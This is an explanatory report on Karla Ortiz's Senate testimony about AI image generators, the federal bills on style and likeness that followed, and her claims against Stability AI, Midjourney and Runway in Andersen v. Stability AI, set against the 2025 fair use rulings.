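Ortiz accepts that copyright doesn't protect style, and says she has learned from other artists' styles and hopes others learn from hers. In her written answers, she distinguished style as a broad approach, such as surrealism or fantasy art, from style as the particular way one person makes pictures. She asks for a right to stop companies from commercialising her name as a way to get her particular style, but she doesn't ask to own either kind of style. She told senators that people had used her name in prompts thousands of times.

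The law she had in mind is a federal right of publicity, which would let people control the commercial use of their name or likeness. Many states already have their own version, but Ortiz wrote that claims under state law often fail because federal copyright law overrides them or because of state laws that protect speech. Authors Alliance's *Federal Right of Publicity Takes Center Stage in Senate Hearing on AI* (2023) reported that Sag also wanted a federal right to replace the "hodgepodge" of state laws.

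Ortiz and Sag disagreed about statutory damages, which are sums set by law that a winner can claim without proving a loss. Sag opposed them because they attract "opportunistic lawyers". He would let courts award damages for proven losses and order a company to stop, even if it had to retrain its model. His worry is reasonable, but Ortiz has a good reason to want statutory damages, because an artist can hardly ever show which client typed her name into a generator instead of hiring her.

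Brooks accepted the need for clear rules against the improper use of someone's likeness, such as a false endorsement, but wanted to leave room for "free experimentation with style". Fortune (2023) reported that Rao wanted creators to be able to sue anyone who makes money by using AI to imitate them or their style, and to claim statutory damages. His proposal went further than Ortiz on style, but it would make the user liable for the imitation, whereas she wants AI systems to be "legally accountable at the source".

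A right limited to names would also be easy to get around, because users could still fine-tune a model on an artist's pictures. It would stop a company from advertising that its product can imitate Karla Ortiz's style, but the product could still imitate it.

On 2 June, three members of the U.S. House of Representatives introduced a bill much like Rao's proposal. The *CREATOR Act* (2026) would let visual artists sue over "stylistic impersonation". The imitator must have deliberately used AI to emulate a particular artist, and the result must be likely to mislead a reasonable viewer or affect the market for the artist's work. Typing the artist's name into a prompt would count as evidence of intent. Statutory damages would start at $10,000 per work and reach $150,000 in the worst cases.

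The bill would go further than Ortiz asked by protecting style itself, which she had conceded. But it would not let anyone sue solely over training data, which is her main complaint, and the maker of a general-purpose generator would be liable only if it had both configured the system to imitate a specific artist and expressly marketed it that way. Adobe presents this narrowness as a virtue in *The CREATOR Act is the protection artists need* (2026). The narrowness suits Adobe, which sells an image generator, though it also spares artists who use AI without copying anyone.

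### What happened to her requests to Congress?

Ortiz made three main requests in July 2023 and added others in August, including the tax. Congress does not appear to have enacted any of them by late 2026.

| Request | Where it stands in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| State in the Copyright Act that only human authors get copyright | No sign of an amendment, but the Copyright Office already applied this rule in 2023 |
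| Make AI companies disclose their training data | No sign of a general federal requirement |
| Let people sue over training without consent, with statutory damages | Not law, and the CREATOR Act excludes suits based solely on training |
| Create a federal right of publicity | A bill on voice and likeness passed a Senate committee but stalled on the floor |
| Tax companies that replace jobs with generative AI | No sign of such a tax |

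The rule on human authorship matters to her trade because a studio that can't own a generated picture has a reason to keep paying people. Disclosure had the widest support at the hearing. Ortiz wants companies always to publish all their training records. Sag would let them withhold some information to protect trade secrets and personal data, but he too thought existing law inadequate. He proposed compulsory record-keeping, public summaries, government audits and a simple way for people to check whether a model had used their work. That check would give Ortiz much of what she needs from disclosure. The tax is her least developed idea. She gave it one line and didn't propose a rate or a test for when AI has replaced a job.

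The right of publicity has come closest to becoming law. Four senators who attended the hearing back the NO FAKES Act (Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn, *Blackburn, Coons, Salazar, Dean, Colleagues Introduce Revised Version of NO FAKES Act*, 2026). The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously on 18 June 2026 (McDermott, *Senate Judiciary Moves NO FAKES Act One Step Closer to Passage*, 2026). According to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026), Senator Ted Cruz alone blocked a Blackburn bill on deepfakes on 30 September, evidently the same one. A single senator can block a bill only when its sponsor tries to pass it without a vote, so the bill could still come back.

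Even if the NO FAKES Act passes, it probably won't help Ortiz much. Axios' *Bipartisan members introduce new bill to protect creators from AI style theft* (2026) notes that the bill covers replicas of a person's voice, face, likeness or performance, but doesn't explicitly cover visual style. A prompt with her name in it produces an imitation of her paintings, not her likeness. The CREATOR Act fits her case better, but when its sponsors introduced it in June, the House only referred it to a committee. Both bills will lapse if Congress doesn't pass them before its term ends in early January 2027.

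## What have the courts decided about her claims?

No court has decided whether companies broke the law by training image generators on Ortiz's pictures. Judge William Orrick, who is hearing her suit in San Francisco, has so far decided only which claims can go ahead. She lost her copyright claims against the three companies she first sued because she hadn't registered her works in time. She still has a copyright claim against a fourth company, Runway, and two claims that Midjourney misused her name and the look of her work.

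### Why registration mattered

The case, *Andersen v. Stability AI*, is named after Sarah Andersen, who draws the comic "Sarah's Scribbles". She, Ortiz and Kelly McKernan filed their *Class Action Complaint* (2023) on 13 January 2023 against Stability AI, Midjourney and DeviantArt, an art-sharing site that had launched its own generator based on Stable Diffusion. They proposed a class action on behalf of a much larger group, and a judge would decide later whether they could represent it.

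The artists' lawyers called Stable Diffusion a "21st-century collage tool" and argued that every image it makes infringes the copyright in the images it was trained on. They also conceded that its output was unlikely to be "a close match for any specific image in the training data". The companies relied heavily on that concession when they asked Judge Orrick to dismiss the case.

On a motion to dismiss, a judge assumes that the plaintiffs' facts are true and asks whether they would show that the defendants broke the law. Even by that standard, Orrick found the complaint "defective in numerous respects" in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Motions to Dismiss and Strike* (30 October 2023). He dismissed almost all the claims but let the plaintiffs amend most of them. The main claim he allowed to proceed was Andersen's, that Stability AI had copied her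 registered works to train Stable Diffusion.

Orrick permanently dismissed Ortiz's copyright claims. An artist owns the copyright in a picture as soon as she makes it, but the owner of a US work generally has to register it with the Copyright Office before suing over it. Ortiz's lawyers said that the training data included at least twelve of her works, but neither she nor McKernan had registered their works. On 19 July 2023, a week after Ortiz testified in the Senate, a lawyer for the artists told Orrick that they weren't pursuing copyright claims for her or McKernan, so he never considered whether anyone had infringed her copyrights. *Federal Judge Dismissive of AI Complaint*, by the law firm MSK, agrees with the dismissal but finds it unclear what he intended by making it permanent.

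Open Legal Blog Archive's *Case Update Andersen v. Stability AI* (2023), among others, criticizes the registration rule. The rule is especially hard on people who post a lot of pictures, which is why Ortiz had asked the Copyright Office to let artists register in bulk. In addition, an owner who registers after the copying has begun and more than three months after publishing the work usually can't claim statutory damages or legal fees. She instead has to prove what she lost or what the copier earned from her pictures, which is difficult when they are a handful among billions.

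Orrick also dismissed the claims that the companies had violated the artists' right of publicity, but let the artists try again. Their lawyers had told him the claims were about companies using artists' names in advertising, not users typing names into prompts, but hadn't given an example of any company advertising with the three plaintiffs' names.

In Stable Diffusion Litigation's *Case updates*, the artists' lawyers called the ruling positive because the artists' most significant claim had survived. That was a fair description of the case overall, but the surviving claim was Andersen's, and Ortiz needed new claims to remain a plaintiff.

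### How she came back

The artists' lawyers filed Joseph Saveri Law Firm's *First Amended Complaint* (2023) on 29 November. It added seven artists, including Greg Rutkowski and Brom, and one defendant, Runway, a New York company that had trained version 1.5 of Stable Diffusion.

Ortiz had by then registered some of her works. Her lawyers concede in a footnote that she did so after the first complaint, and that she therefore makes no copyright claim against Stability AI, Midjourney or DeviantArt. But Runway wasn't a defendant until November, so she had registered before suing it. The lawyers brought the claim against Runway for six artists who had registered earlier, for a proposed class of other copyright owners, and for "Karla Ortiz Individually". Since she is suing Runway only for herself, her claim shouldn't depend on whether Orrick approves the class.

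Ortiz's lawyers say Runway downloaded her pictures using the links in LAION-5B, made versions with added noise during training, produced a model that is itself a copy, and distributed that model to the public. They ask for statutory damages as well as her actual losses. But by their own account the copying began in 2022, before she registered her copyrights, so she will probably have trouble getting statutory damages.

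Her other new claims are against Midjourney. Its chief executive, David Holz, had posted a list of more than 4,700 artists, including Ortiz, on the chat service Discord to show which styles the generator could produce. Holz said the names came from "wikipedia and magic the gathering", and Ortiz paints *Magic* cards. She and four other artists on the list sued under the Lanham Act, the federal trademark law. They claim that Midjourney falsely implied they endorsed it, and that it profits when users imitate their trade dress, the distinctive look by which buyers recognize who made something.

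### The ruling of August 2024

The companies again asked Orrick to dismiss the case, and this time they mostly failed. His reasons are in the court's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motions to Dismiss* (2024), dated 12 August. Between them, his two rulings left Ortiz in this position:

| Ortiz's claim | Against | What Orrick did |
|---|---|---|
| Copyright infringement | Stability AI, Midjourney, DeviantArt | Dismissed it for good in 2023 |
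| Copyright infringement | Runway | Let it go ahead in 2024 |
| False endorsement | Midjourney | Let it go ahead in 2024 |
| Imitation of trade dress | Midjourney | Let it go ahead in 2024 |
| Removal of signatures and other copyright information | Stability AI, Midjourney, Runway | Dismissed it for good in 2024 |
| Unjust enrichment | Stability AI, Midjourney, Runway | Dismissed it in 2024, with one more chance to amend |

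The claim about signatures failed because Orrick read the law as covering only identical copies, a point he acknowledged was unsettled. The artists hadn't alleged that Stable Diffusion could produce an identical copy of any of their works. He dismissed the unjust enrichment claim because, as written, it was in substance a copyright claim. The artists filed another amended complaint on 31 October 2024, according to The Fashion Law's *Andersen, et al., v. Stability AI Ltd., et al*, but by autumn 2026 only the copyright and Lanham Act claims remained.

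Runway challenged the theory that the finished model is itself an infringing copy, but hadn't asked the judge to dismiss the claim that it copied pictures for training. The theory has much wider consequences than the training claim because it would make anyone who distributes the model a potential infringer, including DeviantArt, which hadn't trained any model.

Orrick let the theory go ahead. He reasoned that a model might contain a picture as a mathematical representation, just as a film is still a film on videotape. The artists had pointed to research in which Stable Diffusion reproduced training images and to pictures made with their names as prompts. They had also cited Emad Mostaque, then head of Stability AI, who had boasted that the company compressed 100,000 gigabytes of images into a two-gigabyte file that could "recreate" any of them.

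The boast can't be literally true. Stability AI trained on about two billion images, so a two-gigabyte file has room for roughly one byte per image, enough for a single letter of text. The model can still hold a few pictures in much more detail than the rest. DeviantArt cited a study in which Nicholas Carlini and colleagues looked for copies of 350,000 of the most duplicated training images and found 109 near-copies, or about 0.03%. Orrick refused to consider the study at that stage. He will have to consider this kind of evidence eventually, and it is likely to be a problem for Ortiz because she needs to show that the model contains pictures she registered.

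Orrick ruled that the artists' theory is plausible enough to test, which gave them a right to seek evidence from the companies. He did not decide whether Stable Diffusion contains Ortiz's work. He left for later the question of whether copies come from a "glitch", as Stability AI maintains, or from the design, as the artists maintain.

### Her name and her look

The false endorsement claim depends on whether a reasonably careful customer would think the artists on Holz's list had approved of Midjourney. Orrick thought he needed evidence to answer this. He added that, even if the list wasn't enough, the artists also alleged that Midjourney had displayed pictures made with their names in an online gallery called Showcase. The complaint names Andersen and Brom as examples from the gallery, so Ortiz's claim may depend more on the list. Her fame as an opponent of image generators also seems awkward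 for her claim, although a customer who knows her only from *Magic* could still be misled.

The trade dress claim is more ambitious. The artists argue that a component called CLIP, which links words to pictures, works as a database of each artist's look that users can call up by name. To win, Ortiz has to say what her look consists of. Her lawyers describe it as "a mixture of classical realism and impressionism", often with fantastical, macabre and surrealist themes. That could describe many fantasy painters, whereas Andersen's lawyers can point to something more specific, a recurring young woman with big eyes and a striped shirt.

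Orrick accepted that some of these descriptions were vague and possibly too broad when read alone, but said he had to consider them together with the pictures, the list and the way CLIP works. He also acknowledged a leading textbook's view that courts have "almost uniformly" refused to protect an artist's style as a trademark. The claim is in tension with Ortiz's concession to senators that she doesn't want to own a style, and it seems the least likely of her three remaining claims to succeed. In December 2025, Midjourney was still asking the court to make the artists explain what their trade dress was.

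### Evidence and delays

By January 2026 there were eight plaintiffs, according to the *Joint Case Management Statement* (2026) that the two sides filed on the 13th. McKernan was no longer among them, and neither was Hawke Southworth, who had joined in 2023. Together the companies had handed over about 273,000 pages of documents, and the artists about 180,000, more than any single company.

The training data is far larger. Runway supplied more than 60 terabytes of LAION-5B data, and Stability AI gave access to about 100 terabytes in over 260,000 files without an index. The artists asked for a guide to the files. Stability AI replied that it kept the data that way and didn't have to explain how the files related to particular models.

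The artists wanted Ben Zhao of the Glaze team to examine the companies' confidential data, but Orrick upheld an order barring him, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World, a site that follows AI copyright cases. Zhao's work on tools to thwart the companies' models presumably counted against him. In January 2026 the artists said they were struggling to find a qualified machine-learning expert willing to testify.

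In June 2025, Magistrate Judge Lisa Cisneros, who handles disputes over evidence in the case, refused to make Midjourney hand over datasets from outside LAION, because the artists had sued only over LAION's. They can ask again if they can explain how the contents would help answer a fair use defence. For now, a ruling in the case may reveal little about newer models trained on other pictures.

On 12 January 2026 the artists asked Orrick to let them file a third amended complaint that would add evidence of further copying by Midjourney and DeviantArt and refine the proposed classes. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Artist Plaintiffs seek leave to file 3rd amended complaint* (2026) reported that the new allegations included DeviantArt's use of registered works by the photographer Jingna Zhang. The companies said in the joint filing that they would respond under the ordinary rules. The artists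 weren't trying to revive Ortiz's own copyright claims against those two companies with these changes, and the basic claims in the case were the same that autumn.

In March 2026, in one of two later orders about money, Cisneros told Stability AI to list its business customers, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Magistrate Judge Cisneros grants Sarah Andersen’s discovery request* (2026). She accepted that the list was relevant to fair use, including harm to the artists' market. If the list includes studios or publishers that used to hire illustrators, it could help the artists a good deal.

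In November she told the artists to itemise by source all their income from art from 2020 through 2025, though they don't have to hand over tax returns, ChatGPT Is Eating the World reported. This should provide the figures missing from Ortiz's Senate testimony about lost work. Covid halted film productions in 2020, strikes shut down much of Hollywood in 2023, and Ortiz has spent a lot of time campaigning. A fall in her income after 2022 therefore wouldn't by itself show that image generators caused it, though the loss of a particular regular client might.

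The artists have asked for most of the recent delays. In February 2026 Orrick moved the hearing on summary judgment (a ruling without a trial when the important facts aren't in dispute) from November 2026 to February 2027. On 28 September he moved it again, over Stability AI's objection, to 29 September 2027. PayAuthors' *Judge Orrick pushes the class certification and summary judgment hearing* (2026) reports that he will consider class status at the same hearing. The trial was due to start on 5 April 2027 but no longer has a date. Orrick wrote that he did not expect to allow any more delays, and in October he refused a request from both sides for extra time on one set of written questions.

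### Would fair use protect the companies?

Even if Ortiz proves that Runway copied her pictures, Runway can still win by showing fair use. US courts decide this by considering the purpose of the copying, the nature of the original, how much the copier took, and the effect on the original's market. In 2024 DeviantArt asked Orrick to find fair use from the complaint alone, but he refused because he needed evidence.

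Two other judges in the same federal district ruled on fair use in June 2025, both in cases about books. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup ruled that training a language model on books was fair use and "exceedingly transformative", meaning that it used the books for a very different purpose. He also ruled that keeping a library of pirated books was not fair use, and Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle. Two days after Alsup's ruling, in *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta, largely because the plaintiffs had offered too little evidence of market harm. He thought that training without permission would often be illegal, because a model can flood a market with competing works even if none of them copies a particular book. Alsup had rejected that argument, comparing it to a complaint about teaching schoolchildren to write well.

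Neither ruling binds Orrick. Both judges considered training highly transformative, and their reasons could apply to pictures as well as text. Chhabria's argument about flooded markets could help artists even more than authors, because an AI can generate a replacement for a book cover in seconds, while few readers at the time would have accepted a generated novel in place of a human author's. The argument fits Rutkowski's account of losing cover work. But Ortiz would need evidence of market harm, which the plaintiffs in *Kadrey* lacked.

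The cases also differ on whether the models' output copies protected work. The artists claim that image generators reproduce it. The plaintiffs in *Bartz* didn't claim that the model gave users infringing text, and in *Kadrey* nobody could get Meta's model to produce more than about 50 words from any of the plaintiffs' books. In 2024 Orrick called image generators "materially different" from the language models in *Kadrey*, but he was discussing an earlier ruling on whether Meta's model was itself a copy of the books, so his remark doesn't show what he thinks of Chhabria's fair use decision.

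Alsup's ruling on piracy is harder to apply to LAION-5B, because the dataset's links lead to ordinary web pages. Some of the pictures on those pages may have been posted without permission. The artists' exhibits show links to Brom's book illustrations on Tumblr, Pinterest and a Russian magazine's site. Still, downloading a picture that a fan has posted publicly seems less blameworthy than taking millions of books from pirate libraries, and Orrick may treat the two differently.

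The 2025 rulings make it harder for Ortiz to win on training alone and make evidence of copied output or lost sales more valuable. There doesn't yet seem to be a US ruling on fair use by an image generator. In April 2026 Judge Trina Thompson let most of the photo agency Getty Images' suit against Stability AI go ahead, according to AI Law Wiki's *News Getty Images Stability AI Ruling 2026* (2026), but she too was ruling on a motion to dismiss. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Sarah Andersen’s copyright lawsuit, the 1st filed v. AI companies* (2026) noted in February that the music publishers' suit against Anthropic was next in line for a summary judgment ruling.

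### The studios' suits

Disney, which owns Ortiz's longtime client Marvel, is also suing Midjourney. Disney and Universal filed their case in Los Angeles on 11 June 2025, and Warner Bros. filed another on 4 September. The studios have an advantage over Ortiz because they own famous characters that are easy to recognise in a generated picture, so they don't have to prove that a model contains a hidden copy of an oil painting or that one person owns a way of painting.

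A win for Disney could help Ortiz. The same appeals court covers Los Angeles and San Francisco, so its decision in Disney's case would bind Orrick on the same legal questions. But if Midjourney has to pay for copying Doctor Strange, the money will go to Disney. Disney could also settle by licensing its characters to Midjourney without her consent.
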